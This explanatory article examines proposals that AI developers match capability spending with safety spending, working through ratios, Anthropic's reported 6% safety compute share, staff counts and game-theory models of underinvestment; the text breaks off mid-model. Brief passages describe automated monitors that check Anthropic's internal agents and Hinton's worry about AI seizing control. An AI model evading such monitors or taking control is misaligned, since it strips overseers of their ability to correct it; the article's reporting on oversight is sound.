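# Matching AI capability spending with safety spending: the proposals and whether they could work

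## What is being proposed, and by whom?

Companies that build advanced artificial intelligence do research to make it more capable and research to make it safe. Since 2023, some scientists have proposed that these companies spend on safety a set proportion of what they spend on capability. The proposed proportions range from a small minimum share to equal amounts, and some of the best-known appeals name no proportion. The computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto and Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal have done the most to publicize the idea. They shared the 2018 Turing Award, often called the Nobel Prize of computing, with Yann LeCun for the work on neural networks that led to present AI systems.

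### Counting what a company spends

Frontier developers are companies, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, that train the most capable AI models of their time. Their capability research makes models able to do more, and includes both training stronger models and testing better methods. Their safety research is meant to make models less likely to cause serious harm through accidents, misuse or loss of human control. Most of their remaining work is inference, which means running finished models to answer paying users' requests.

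One can measure safety and capability spending in money, staff or compute, which is the computing power a company uses, measured in chip time or its cost. Ten people who study a finished model's answers may use far fewer chips than ten people who train its successor, so a safety team could make up a tenth of the research staff but use a hundredth of the research compute. A percentage therefore means little without its unit, and it also matters what total it is a share of.

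A journalist could accurately describe the same company's safety spending with three different figures. For example, an invented company might put 50 of its 100 units of compute into capability research, 5 into safety research and 45 into serving customers. Its safety share, meaning safety spending divided by a stated total, is 5% of all compute or 9.1% of research compute (5 divided by 55). Its matching ratio, meaning safety spending relative to capability spending, is 1 to 10.

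If customer demand grows and serving it takes 145 units of compute instead of 45, while research compute stays the same, the safety share of all compute halves to 2.5%, even though the safety team has as much compute as before. The safety share of research compute remains 9.1%.

A target such as "a third for safety" depends just as much on which total it refers to. A third of the original company's research compute is 18.3 units, which leaves 36.7 for capability research, a ratio of 1 to 2. A third of *all* its compute is 33.3 units. If customers keep their 45, capability research gets the remaining 21.7, so safety gets about one and a half times as much compute as capability research.

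If all research is either capability work or safety work, and *r* is the ratio of safety spending to capability spending, then safety's share of research spending is *r* / (1 + *r*). A ratio of 1 to 1 gives safety a share of one half, and a ratio of 1 to 2 gives it one third.

### One to one

Hinton left Google in the spring of 2023. He did so to speak more freely about the dangers of AI, according to BNN Bloomberg's *50-50 chance that AI outsmarts humanity, Geoffrey Hinton says* (2024). In a tweet of 5 May 2023, which Fortune (2023) reprinted, he wrote that the possible benefits were so great that we should continue to develop the technology "but also put comparable resources into making sure it's safe". This is a loose matching ratio, because "comparable" need not mean equal and "resources" could be money, chips or people.

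Hinton gave his reasons in interviews during the same weeks. He counted himself among those who think the risk is existential and close, and he did not expect development to halt, because he thought China would continue if the United States stopped. That left the question of how much safety work would be done alongside it. His reasoning supports doing a lot of safety work, but it does not justify a one-to-one ratio over, say, one to three, and he offered no calculation to support that choice.

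In University of Toronto's *Risks of artificial intelligence must be considered as the technology evolves*, he also described the imbalance in terms of people, with 99 very smart people trying to make AI better and one trying to work out how to stop it from taking over, and added that "maybe you want to be more balanced". The ratio is surely a figure of speech. He argued that before a system becomes smarter than its developers, they should study how it might try to take control, because he was not convinced that a good AI could hold back a bad one afterwards. He thought governments could "maybe encourage" the big companies to put in comparable resources, which is weaker than requiring them to.

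Bengio's part in the one-to-one proposal is harder to establish than Hinton's. *Bengio, Hinton and others call for more enforcement, spending on AI safety* (Hemmadi, 2023) reported that October that both men had earlier argued for a ratio as high as one to one, but cited no speech or document. Hinton's tweet fits that description well enough, but Bengio's best-known statement from that summer makes a different proposal. *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (Bengio, 2023), presented to a US Senate subcommittee in July, urged listeners to "invest immediately and massively" in research on safe systems and on countermeasures against dangerous ones, on a scale he compared with the space program and nuclear technologies. Bengio was addressing governments and did not ask companies to match their capability spending with safety spending. He wanted neutral bodies, ideally non-profit and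 non-governmental, to lead the work on countermeasures.

Bengio's reasons were the size of the risks and the "comparatively little investment" so far in addressing them. A few days later he made the economic argument to a federal advisory committee, in *NAIAC written statement by Yoshua Bengio* (2023). He found it plausible that AI at and beyond human level could be worth quadrillions of dollars, as the computer scientist Stuart Russell had estimated, but he thought the world would see such gains only if it also identified and reduced the risks. So the claim that Bengio wanted one-to-one matching rests, for now, on a single sentence by Hemmadi.

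### One third

On 24 October 2023, a week before the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in England, Hinton, Bengio and 22 other experts released *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023). The paper asked for at least one third of AI research and development (R&D) budgets to go to safety and ethical use. The first version addressed companies and governments, as VentureBeat reported at the time. The version published in *Science* on 20 May 2024 addresses "major tech companies and public funders". The one-third share applies to each organisation's own AI R&D budget, which excludes the cost of serving customers.

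The work that would count towards the third is broad. It includes:

- overseeing models that can produce false but convincing output, and keeping them reliable in unfamiliar situations;
- interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model;
- testing for dangerous capabilities, and for a model's inclination to use them;
- assessing risk in society at large, and building defences against AI-enabled cyberattacks, influence operations and biological threats;
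- reducing bias and taking in the values of the many populations that AI will affect.

Including "ethical use" makes this much broader than safety research as defined above, which concerns serious harm. A company that counted all of it would reach a third sooner than one that counted only work on catastrophic misuse or loss of control.

The request is also odd because Bengio and colleagues describe a third of the R&D budget as "comparable to their funding for AI capabilities". If R&D consists only of capability and safety work, a third for safety leaves twice as much for capability. Safety can get a third and still match capability only if the remaining third goes to something else, such as designing products around the models. The paper does not specify which split is intended, so it is hard to tell whether Hinton, by signing, was asking for less than he had in May or thought he was repeating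 the same request.

The stated reason for choosing a third, rather than a quarter or a half, is "the stakes". Bengio and colleagues give several reasons for spending more on safety. Investment in training the most advanced models was tripling every year, while only an estimated 1–3% of AI publications dealt with safety. They also judged that the open problems in safety, unlike many problems of capability, could not be solved just with more computing power and bigger models, and were unlikely to solve themselves as models improved. None of these reasons establishes how much more to spend. The share of publications does not measure spending either, so it cannot show how far companies then were from a third. Bengio told the press that day that AI was "progressing much faster than the precautions taken" (Carrier Management, 2023), which is a reason to spend soon but does not help set the amount.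 The economist Charles Jones later tried to calculate the right amount.

The one-third figure comes at the end of the paper's section on technical research, and Bengio and colleagues did not ask governments to enforce it. Their proposals with legal force are in the next section, on governance: licences for exceptionally capable systems, legal liability for harm that developers could have foreseen and prevented, and safety cases, which are documented arguments, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

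### The figure in later joint statements

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are meetings at which Chinese and Western scientists agree on joint statements. Bengio, Russell and two Chinese computer scientists, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, convened the first in October 2023 at Ditchley Park near Oxford. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) contains the resulting statement, dated 31 October, one week after the paper. The signatories wanted leading developers to commit at least a third of their AI R&D spending to safety, and government agencies to support academic and non-profit work on safety and governance "in at least the same proportion". This is slightly more demanding than the paper's proposal, which also counted spending on ethical use towards the third. The statement argues that adequate safety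 will take "immense research progress" but, like the paper, does not explain how its reasoning leads to the figure of a third.

IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), signed at the second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, repeated the figure. It called for developers and government funders to invest at least one third of their AI R&D budgets in safety, on the grounds that the field needed more funding to grow. Hinton signed this statement and the next one, though not the first, according to the list of signatories in *International Dialogues on AI Safety*. Several people from companies also signed, including Zhang Peng, chief executive of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, and Li Hang, head of research at TikTok's owner, ByteDance. The statement did not set up any way to hold companies to the one-third minimum.

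IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, from a September 2024 meeting in Venice, no longer gave a number. It proposed a set of global funds for independent research on safety and on verification, meaning ways for states to check the safety claims of developers and perhaps of other states. The funds were to grow to "a significant fraction" of the world's spending on AI R&D. The earlier statements had asked each developer to change the split of its own budget. The Venice statement instead called for money held outside the developers, with states, philanthropists and corporations paying in, because a check on a company's safety claims is worth more when the company does not control it. A developer could pay into such a fund without changing how it divides its own budget.

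Hinton and Bengio both signed the statement from the July 2025 Shanghai meeting. According to the organisers' summary in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, it calls for safety assurance from developers, internationally verifiable red lines, and research on systems that are safe by design, but not for a spending share. The London declaration of 2026, which Bengio signed, concerns AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) lists its priorities as protecting critical infrastructure, strengthening safeguards on frontier models and developing better evaluations, and doesn't mention a budget share either. On this evidence, the one-third figure appeared in the dialogues for about five months, from October 2023 to March 2024, after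 which the scientists turned to requiring developers to demonstrate safety and setting red lines for AI systems.

### What Hinton and Bengio have asked for since

Hinton repeatedly raised the question of resources for safety, usually without proposing a ratio. In June 2024 he told BNN Bloomberg that the dispute inside OpenAI had been between people interested in safety, such as its former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, who wanted significant resources for it, and people interested in profit, such as its chief executive Sam Altman, who did not want to spend too much on it. OpenAI had pledged in 2023 to give safety work 20% of the compute it had secured by then. Digital Watch's *Keynote interview with Geoffrey Hinton (remote) and Nicholas Thompson (in-person)* summarises him as urging governments to mandate substantial investment in safety, much as environmental law obliges other industries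 to pay for clean-up and prevention, and to fund independent researchers directly. By the end of 2025 he was also discussing what safety research should aim for. Zhao (2025) reports his suggestion that developers should make AI systems care about people as a mother cares for her infant, a view he had held for only a few months.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), a research agenda from July 2026, is the most recent document bearing Bengio's name that deals with investment. Bengio sat on its steering committee, and more than 100 people from 13 countries contributed. Casper and Mindermann write that investment in capabilities continues to outpace safety efforts, and that public and private investment in safety research must accelerate to "keep pace" with the growth of what AI systems can do. Their reasons are that present science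 does not adequately cover some severe risks and that doubts about safety are holding back the use of AI. The executive summary and introduction do not specify what share of spending should go to safety.

"Keeping pace" is a weaker demand than it sounds, because the ratio of safety research to capability research only rises if safety research grows faster. If the invented company doubles its capability research from 50 units to 100 and its safety research from 5 to 10, the ratio is still 1 to 10.

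| Who | Date | Ratio or share | What is counted | Share of what | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton, tweet in Fortune | May 2023 | "Comparable", so roughly one to one | "Resources", no unit given | Set against AI development | No |
| Bengio, Senate testimony | July 2023 | None; "massively" | Research effort, chiefly public money | Not stated | No |
| Bengio and colleagues | October 2023; *Science*, May 2024 | At least one third | Money, for safety and ethical use | AI R&D budgets of large technology companies and public funders | No |
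| IDAIS at Oxford, text in Center for Human-Compatible AI | October 2023 | At least one third | Money, for safety; governance research too for governments | Leading developers' AI R&D; "the same proportion" for governments | No; asks for a voluntary commitment |
| IDAIS at Beijing | March 2024 | At least one third | Money, for safety | AI R&D budgets of developers and government funders | No |
| IDAIS at Venice | September 2024 | "A significant fraction" | Money in independent funds | Global AI R&D spending | No |
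| Casper and Mindermann | July 2026 | None; "keep pace" | Public and private research investment | Set against growth in capabilities | No |

### A ratio, a minimum share, or simply more

These appeals make at least three different demands, though people often treat them as one demand of varying strength. In his tweet, Hinton asks for a matching ratio, which ties safety spending to capability spending. The one-third figure is a minimum share, which ties safety spending to a total. A rule that the share must not fall below a set level is a spending floor, and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has since proposed one. Bengio, in his testimony, and the Singapore agenda call for much more safety spending than now, which ties it only to its own past level.

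The last of these is the easiest to meet without changing anything relevant to the other two. Bengio and colleagues say that investment in training the most advanced models triples each year. Suppose the invented company triples its spending in a year on both capability research, from 50 units to 150, and safety research, from 5 to 15. Its management can truthfully say that it spends three times as much on safety as last year, even though safety is still 9.1% of research spending.

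A minimum share and a matching ratio are equivalent when the total counts only research and all research is either safety or capability research. They differ when the total includes anything else. The invented company only just meets a floor of 5% of *all* compute. If the compute it uses to serve customers grew to 145 units, it would have to double its safety research to about 10 units to keep complying, even though its capability research had not grown. A matching ratio would not require that increase.

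Whether a ratio is the right thing to set depends on how one understands the danger. *The AI Belief-Consistency Letter*, a forum post, treats the problem as a race between capability and alignment, the part of safety research that tries to make models do what people intend. Only relative speed matters in a race, so doubling alignment spending should help about as much as halving capability spending. For the invented company, doubling alignment spending gives 10 to 50 and halving capability spending gives 5 to 25, both of which are 1 to 5. The post allows that it might instead take four times the alignment money to match a halving of capability spending. But if some safety problem needs a fixed amount of work before a given model exists, the race comparison is misleading, and a small company at 1 to 1 could do less good than a large one at 1 to 10.

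A ratio also doesn't specify whether a company should reach it by adding safety work or by taking resources away from capability research, which would slow capability down. Hinton, at least, does not seem to want a slowdown for its own sake. He has called slowing AI both infeasible and "not the main point", according to IT World Canada's *The world according to Hinton*, and would rather see a "huge effort" to make the systems benevolent. If the invented company holds research at 55 units, a one-to-one ratio means cutting capability research from 50 units to 27.5. If it leaves capability research alone, it has to find another 45 units of compute for safety, as much as it now uses to serve all its customers.

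## How much do AI companies spend on safety now?

Anthropic estimates that about 6% of the compute it used for AI R&D in one week of July 2026 went to safety work. This figure is the closest to what the proposals address because it compares safety research with a company's own research total. Two other sources are an outside count of safety staff at four companies, which is the only one to cover more than one company, and the accounts Anthropic filed before offering shares to the public. The figures can't be meaningfully averaged because they use different units and totals.

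### One week of compute at Anthropic

On 17 September 2026 Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a post with figures on how much AI research AI itself performs, how well the company oversees its AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with little help), and how it allocates compute. A few days earlier Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on the leading developers to coordinate a slowdown. The company says it included compute because it is "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process" (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). It is easier for an auditor to check how long a chip ran than how much effort a team put into safety.

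According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic reported that safety work received about 6% of its AI R&D compute and about 12% of its AI-driven AI R&D compute in the week of 13 to 20 July. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) describes the latter as the research compute that AI agents direct. Neither compute total includes serving customers.

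The two numbers together say something about the rest of Anthropic's research. Suppose AI agents direct a fraction *a* of research compute, and safety gets 12% of that part and a share *s* of the remainder. Then

0.12*a* + *s*(1 − *a*) = 0.06.

If agents direct a quarter of research compute, safety gets 4% of the compute that people direct. If agents direct half, safety gets none of it, and a larger share for agents would make safety's share negative, which is impossible. So agents directed at most about half of Anthropic's research compute that week, and safety's share of the compute that people directed was below 6%. A likely reason is that people still launch the largest training runs, which use a great deal of compute and count as capability research. Anthropic said that safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*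 (2026), a report from a Chinese technology news site.

At least one outlet, EconoTimes, interpreted the 12% differently. Its *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) describes the figure as the share of research compute that went to AI-driven work, in which case it would not measure safety. Mint, Infobae, IT之家 and Soni's Reuters report, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, all describe it as a safety share, and they are very probably right.

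In the same post, Anthropic also said that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI R&D work, meaning that Claude does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. The company sampled about 15,000 tasks from its work records and had Claude grade how automated each kind was. This percentage is easy to confuse with the other two, but it is based on a count of tasks and does not measure how much compute the agents directed or how much of the work was on safety.

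### What Anthropic counted as safety

Infobae gives alignment, interpretability and evaluations as examples of work that counted as safety. Some work serves both safety and capability, such as a training method that makes a model more reliable and more useful. Soni reports that when compute advanced both equally, Anthropic counted it as capability. The company also left out the compute that runs its safety classifiers, models that screen for dangerous or forbidden uses. It calls its percentages conservative for these reasons.

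Leaving out the classifiers is reasonable if the question is about research, because screening today's traffic protects the public without teaching anyone how to make the next model safe. But running classifiers is still safety spending, and the amount may be large. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies regularly publish how they divide their compute. Its sample disclosure, which uses invented percentages, gives 64% of all compute to capability research, 4% to other research, 4% to safeguard classifiers and 21% to serving customers, with 7% idle. If all the other research is safety research, its share of research compute is 4 / 68, or 5.9%, which is almost exactly Anthropic's figure. Adding the classifiers to both safety and the total raises the share to 8 / 72, or 11.1%. A company with this profile could accurately report either 6% or 11%, depending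 on whether it counted classifiers.

Anthropic's monitoring of its own agents is also hard to classify. In August, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on its most-used internal platform. One automated monitor checked every action before it went ahead, and a second reviewed finished work and flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for another automated check. This monitoring uses compute that could count as safety research, as another kind of safety spending or as an ordinary cost of running agents, and the safety share depends on which definition is used.

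Some of the choices behind Anthropic's 6% figure were "conservative", but others may have raised it. Anthropic counted evaluations as safety work, but some tests of what a model can do also help the people trying to make it do more, so a strict auditor might count some of that compute as capability work. Anthropic classified the work itself, and nobody outside the company has yet confirmed the figure. It plans to embed evaluators from several independent organisations to monitor measurements like these, with access to internal systems and data comparable to that of its own risk assessors.

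A single week is also a short sample. Large training runs start and stop, while a safety team's use of compute probably varies less. Suppose research uses 100 units of compute in an ordinary week, 6 of them for safety, and the safety team's use stays constant. If a new training run adds 50 units, the safety share falls to 4%. If a run finishes and frees 30 units, the share rises to 8.6%. Developers also moved staff and compute to safety during 2026, so a July figure may not represent the whole year. A series of weekly or monthly figures would resolve much of this uncertainty, and Anthropic has said it hopes to keep publishing them.

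Even an exact figure for the share of compute used for safety would miss part of a company's safety work. Anthropic acknowledges that some safety research relies more on human expertise than on computing power, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. Measuring staff work would capture this research, but the available staff figures are much rougher.

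### Counting safety staff from the outside

In March 2026, a Bloomberg Opinion column reported that 373 people worked full time on making AI safe and trustworthy at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. The four companies employed an estimated total of more than 11,000 people, so safety staff made up at most 3.4% of employees. The columnist turned to Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm in London, after the companies declined to give her their own numbers.

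Glass.ai crawled LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other public sources for people doing safety-related work. It defined this work broadly, including aligning models with human values, keeping the systems secure, and trying to prevent chatbots from sending users into psychosis. It also looked beyond obvious job titles and considered "members of technical staff" (a general title at AI companies), people who report security flaws for a reward, and safety fellows on temporary contracts.

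The count of safety staff could be too low or too high. It leaves out anyone who works on safety but has a vague profile or none. It may also include people who report flaws for a reward, who are often not employees, and safety fellows, who may leave after a few months. Much security work protects the company from theft, and whether that counts as safety research depends on what thieves might do with a stolen model.

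OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic told the columnist that the estimates were too low, but again declined to give better ones. Anthropic said that safety was part of the work of all its key teams, and that the figure of 119 safety staff "materially understates" how many of its employees work on reducing risks from advanced AI. OpenAI said that its safety teams were large and growing, and Google DeepMind said that it had an extensive team across the company. xAI did not reply.

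Anthropic's objection is plausible. An engineer who builds training systems may spend a third of her time on safeguards, and a count of full-time safety staff would leave her out. But "embedded" staff are the hardest to verify, and a company that considers safety part of everyone's job could claim almost any number. If Anthropic had twice as many safety staff as Glass.ai found, the figure for the four companies would rise from 3.4% to about 4.5%. To reach 10%, the four companies would need about 1,100 safety staff in total, nearly three times the estimate.

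The 3.4% isn't directly comparable with the 6% of compute or with the proposals for a third. It is a share of all employees, including those in sales, law, finance and customer support, while the proposals concern research. If half of the 11,000 worked in research and development, the same 373 people would be 6.8% of research staff. The figure of half is hypothetical, and the true share probably differs between Google DeepMind, which began as a research laboratory, and companies that sell directly to millions of users.

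The staff count for Anthropic also goes out of date quickly. Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed the company's share prospectus in his newsletter, thezvi, and found a headcount of about 5,300 at the end of September 2026. The 119 safety staff counted in March would be 2.2% of that number, but the company had six months to hire between the two counts.

Other developers may spend a smaller share on safety than Anthropic, since Amodei and his co-founders left OpenAI to build what they called a more safety-focused company. The staff count is consistent with this, with 119 of the 373 people at Anthropic and 254 at the other three companies combined, but it is too rough to rank the companies. It also excludes Meta and the Chinese developers, and Anthropic's compute figures should not be used as estimates for theirs.

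### What the accounts show

Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). The filing is an S-1, the prospectus a company must file before selling shares to the public in the United States. Serving customers accounted for $2.38 billion, or at most 27% of the total. Tom's Hardware estimates that free access to Claude cost at most another $640 million, which leaves at least $5.93 billion for training, research and the company's own use of its models.

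That last amount includes safety research, but Tom's Hardware reports no separate figure for it. The filing describes compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and does not disclose how the company decides the split between training, research and customers. Mowshowitz, who read the filing closely, thought Anthropic was playing down its willingness to bear real costs for safety to look like a normal company to investors.

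Combining the accounts with the July percentage gives a rough estimate of the money involved. If all $5.93 billion was research compute and 6% of it went to safety, Anthropic spent about $356 million on safety compute in six months, or 4% of its whole compute bill. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because the 6% comes from a week after the half-year ended and the $5.93 billion includes internal uses that may not be research. The estimate is also a minimum, and it excludes salaries, which may be a large part of the cost of safety research.

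The accounts do show how fast the total is growing. By the same estimate, training, research and internal use cost Anthropic at least $1.20 billion in the first half of 2025, so this spending grew about fivefold in a year. It also rose from just over half of the compute bill to about two thirds. To keep the safety share of this total constant, Anthropic would have had to multiply its spending on safety compute by nearly five. No safety percentage for 2025 has been published to compare with the one for July 2026, so readers can't tell whether the share has been rising or falling.

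To calculate safety's share of research *money*, one would need to know how a company divides its research budget between machines and people. The economists' term for the part that goes to machines is the capital share. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, suggest tracking the capital share of AI R&D spending, for a different purpose: they want to know how far AI is taking over research, and whether this speeds up capability more than safety. The same number would help here. If *k* is the capital share, *c* is safety's share of compute spending and *p* is its share of spending on research staff, then

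safety's share of research money = *kc* + (1 − *k*)*p*.

If *c* is 6% and safety researchers receive 15% of research pay, safety gets 7.8% of the research budget when four fifths of that budget goes to compute, and 10.5% when it is split evenly between compute and people. In both cases the compute figure understates safety's share of spending, though the gap shrinks as compute takes up more of the budget. Neither the 15% nor the splits between compute and people come from any company.

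### Research papers and outside money

Before Anthropic published its compute figures, people discussing the imbalance often relied on counts of academic papers, such as the 1–3% estimate that Bengio and colleagues used. These counts are a poor guide to spending, because a paper by two graduate students counts as much as one that required months of compute, and companies' unpublished work isn't counted. Developers seem likely to publish safety findings more quickly than commercially valuable ones, in which case the published share would overstate safety's share of companies' work. Universities also publish much of the research, which could raise or lower the figure.

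Philanthropies and governments also fund safety research, much of it outside the companies. This money does not change a company's own ratio, but it does affect the worldwide balance of research. Based on the rough estimate for Anthropic, outside funders would have had to add about $400 million in the first half of 2026 for safety to reach 12% of the combined total of Anthropic's research compute spending and outside safety funding. That would offset the imbalance at only one developer.

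Gifts by the companies or their owners should also be counted separately. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi reports that Amodei mentioned a recent contribution of 5% of Anthropic's stock to a public benefit fund as one of several sacrifices the company had made. Such a fund could spend its money on many things besides AI safety, so the stock should count as safety spending only if the fund commits it to that use.

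### The distance to a third and to one to one

If Anthropic's 6% is right and the other 94% of research compute all goes to capability research, the ratio of safety to capability compute is about 1 to 16. With the total unchanged, safety would need 5.6 times as much compute to reach a third of the total, and 8.3 times as much to reach half, which is a one-to-one match.

Both assumptions are open to doubt. The table keeps the amount of compute fixed and changes only how one classifies it.

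| What one assumes about 100 units of research compute | Safety to capability | Increase needed for one third | Increase needed for one to one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 units are safety and 94 are capability | 1 to 16 | 5.6 times | 8.3 times |
| 6 are safety, 74 are capability and 20 are neither | 1 to 12 | 5.6 times | 6.7 times |
| 10 of the 94 serve both purposes, and half of them count as safety | 1 to 8 | 3.0 times | 4.5 times |
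| Classifiers use another 6 units, which count as safety | 1 to 8 | 2.9 times | 4.4 times |
| An auditor accepts only 3 of the 6 as safety | 1 to 32 | 11 times | 17 times |

The second row affects only the one-to-one target, because the other target, a third of research, doesn't depend on what the rest of the research is. The next two rows correspond to the choices that Anthropic calls conservative. Either would roughly halve the gap, and both together would narrow it further. The amounts in those rows are illustrative, because Anthropic has not said how much compute serves both safety and capabilities or how much its classifiers use. Using the 12% figure instead of the 6% would give a ratio of about 1 to 7, but it would leave out most or all of the compute that people direct, which probably includes the biggest training runs.

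None of these reclassifications brings safety's share close to a third. The share would already be a third only if more than a quarter of Anthropic's research compute was safety work that the company counted as capability. This seems unlikely, though a definition as broad as Bengio and colleagues' "safety and ethical use" would raise the share somewhat.

The increases in the table assume that a company moves compute from capability research to safety. If it instead keeps capability research at 94 units and adds safety compute, it would need 47 units for safety, 7.8 times the present amount, to bring safety to a third of the total. To match capability research, it would need 94 units, 15.7 times the present amount. Total research compute would have to grow by 41% in the first case and 88% in the second.

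Growth makes these targets harder to reach. If research compute grows fivefold in a year, as Anthropic's spending on training, research and internal use did, the original 100 units become 500. Safety compute would have to grow from 6 units to 167 to make up a third of the total, or to 250 to match capabilities compute one to one. That is a 28-fold or 42-fold increase in one year, and the company would also have to find enough useful safety experiments to run.

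## Why might companies spend too little on safety?

Anthropic's 6% is far below a third, but that alone does not make it too little. The economic case for outside pressure rests on several claims, some stronger than others. A company weighs only the gains and losses that reach it, and many of the benefits of safety work go to other people. Most victims of a catastrophe would be neither owners nor customers of the company that caused it, and the owners can lose no more than they own. Rivals can copy safety findings without paying, and a company that shifts resources to safety when its rivals do not may lose its lead.

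### Harm to outsiders, and what owners can lose

Suppose a company runs a 1% risk each year of an accident that would do $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion a year. A safety programme costing $2 billion a year would halve the risk and so prevent $5 billion of expected damage a year, which makes it a bargain for society. But if only 5% of the damage would fall on the company's owners and customers, the programme saves them $250 million a year, and a company that considers only their interests will turn it down.

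Economists call harm that falls on outsiders an externality. Courts can correct it by making the company pay for the damage, but the company can't pay more than it has. If the invented company is worth $100 billion, a trillion-dollar accident costs its owners only $100 billion, and halving the risk saves them $500 million a year on average. The $2 billion programme would pay for itself only if they had at least $400 billion at stake.

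Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, checked whether AI developers could pay for a $20 billion accident, about the most that commercial insurers will cover. Trout, who works for an AI insurer, found that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon easily could, while several start-ups probably could not. He had previously treated developers' inability to pay as the industry's main problem, but was surprised to conclude that other distortions matter at least as much. He doubted that the heads of OpenAI or xAI would behave much differently if they had to set aside even $80 billion in cash for accidents.

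The limit has loosened since then. Trout used valuations of about $60 billion for Anthropic and $300 billion for OpenAI. By September 2026 both companies were planning share sales that could value them in the trillions, according to Hindustan Times' *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis*. Owners with that much to lose have a reason to prevent a $20 billion accident, provided courts would hold them liable. The limit still matters for damage in the trillions, and no court could award compensation for human extinction. The owners would die too, which gives them a strong personal reason to be careful, but they would be a tiny fraction of the people harmed.

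### Findings that rivals can copy

A company that pays for a safety discovery often can't keep the benefit to itself. Suppose a new method costs $40 million to develop and would save each of four developers $15 million. Together they would save $60 million, but if the other three can copy the method, the one that develops it loses $25 million.

Trout thinks this spillover does the most damage to exploratory research, such as the search for a new way of building AI that is safe by design. This research has high upfront costs and may need several breakthroughs before anyone can use it. Companies have much more reason to refine methods they already use, such as training a model on people's ratings of its answers, because they can use the improvement in their next product.

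Safety and capability findings both spill over to other companies, so companies might underinvest in both. Spillovers imply that safety's *share* of spending is too low only if safety findings spread more easily than capability findings. That is plausible, since developers probably publish safety findings sooner, but it is inferred from incentives rather than measured.

### Two companies that would both rather be careful

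Competition is the reason people in the industry give most openly. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition in the summer of 2026 for an international way to slow development. The signatories said that no company could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". In the prisoner's dilemma the headline refers to, each side does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, but both do better if neither acts selfishly than if both do.

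Imagine two companies, A and B, in a market worth 100 units of profit. Each can fund safety properly or neglect it and put the resources into capability. If they make the same choice, they split the market evenly. If only one neglects safety, its stronger model earns it 80 and leaves the other 20. A disaster would wipe out both companies' profits, and its probability is 10% if both fund safety, 25% if one does and 40% if neither does. Multiplying each company's profit by the chance of avoiding disaster gives these expected profits:

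| | B funds safety | B neglects safety |
|---|---|---|
| **A funds safety** | A 45, B 45 | A 15, B 60 |
| **A neglects safety** | A 60, B 15 | A 30, B 30 |

If company B funds safety, company A can earn 60 by neglecting it or 45 by funding it. If B neglects safety, A earns 30 by neglecting it too or 15 by funding it. A therefore earns more by neglecting safety whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both neglect it and earn 30 each, though each would earn 45 if both funded it. This can happen even when both companies understand the danger.

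The dilemma disappears if a company earns 40 instead of 60 when it is the only one neglecting safety. This could happen if the two companies had signed a contract requiring a company to pay 20 to charity if it neglects safety while the other keeps its word, or if customers refused to buy from a careless company when a careful one exists. If B funds safety, A then earns 45 by funding it too and only 40 by neglecting it, so A funds it.

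But mutual neglect can still persist, because if B neglects safety, A still earns 30 by neglecting it too and only 15 by funding it. A should fund safety only if it thinks B is at least 75% likely to do so. A contract would therefore do little good if neither company could check what the other was doing. A fine of 20 for neglect, whatever the rival did, would remove the need for trust, because A would then earn only 10 by neglecting safety alongside B.

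*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum post from August 2026, argues that the real race may already resemble the second version. In its model, two sides each decide whether to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. If *W* is the value of winning and *D* is the harm from disaster, building alone is a bad bet once the probability of disaster exceeds *W* / (*W* + *D*). This threshold is 50% if disaster is as bad as winning is good, and 10% if disaster is nine times as bad. Above the threshold, neither side wants to build if it trusts the other not to.

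The size of *D* depends on whose losses it includes. For shareholders who can lose only their investment, *D* may be small compared with the prize, so restraint benefits them only if disaster is very likely. A chief executive who counts the deaths of everyone on Earth would choose restraint at a much lower probability of disaster. Whether two companies are in a prisoner's dilemma could therefore depend on who manages them.

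### More rivals and better-informed rivals

Real companies differ in ability and can choose any level of care between none and full. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models both features. Each of *n* teams has a random capability *c* between 0 and *μ*, and picks a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the first powerful AI, which succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to every other team, where *e* is the enmity between teams. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone, so at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

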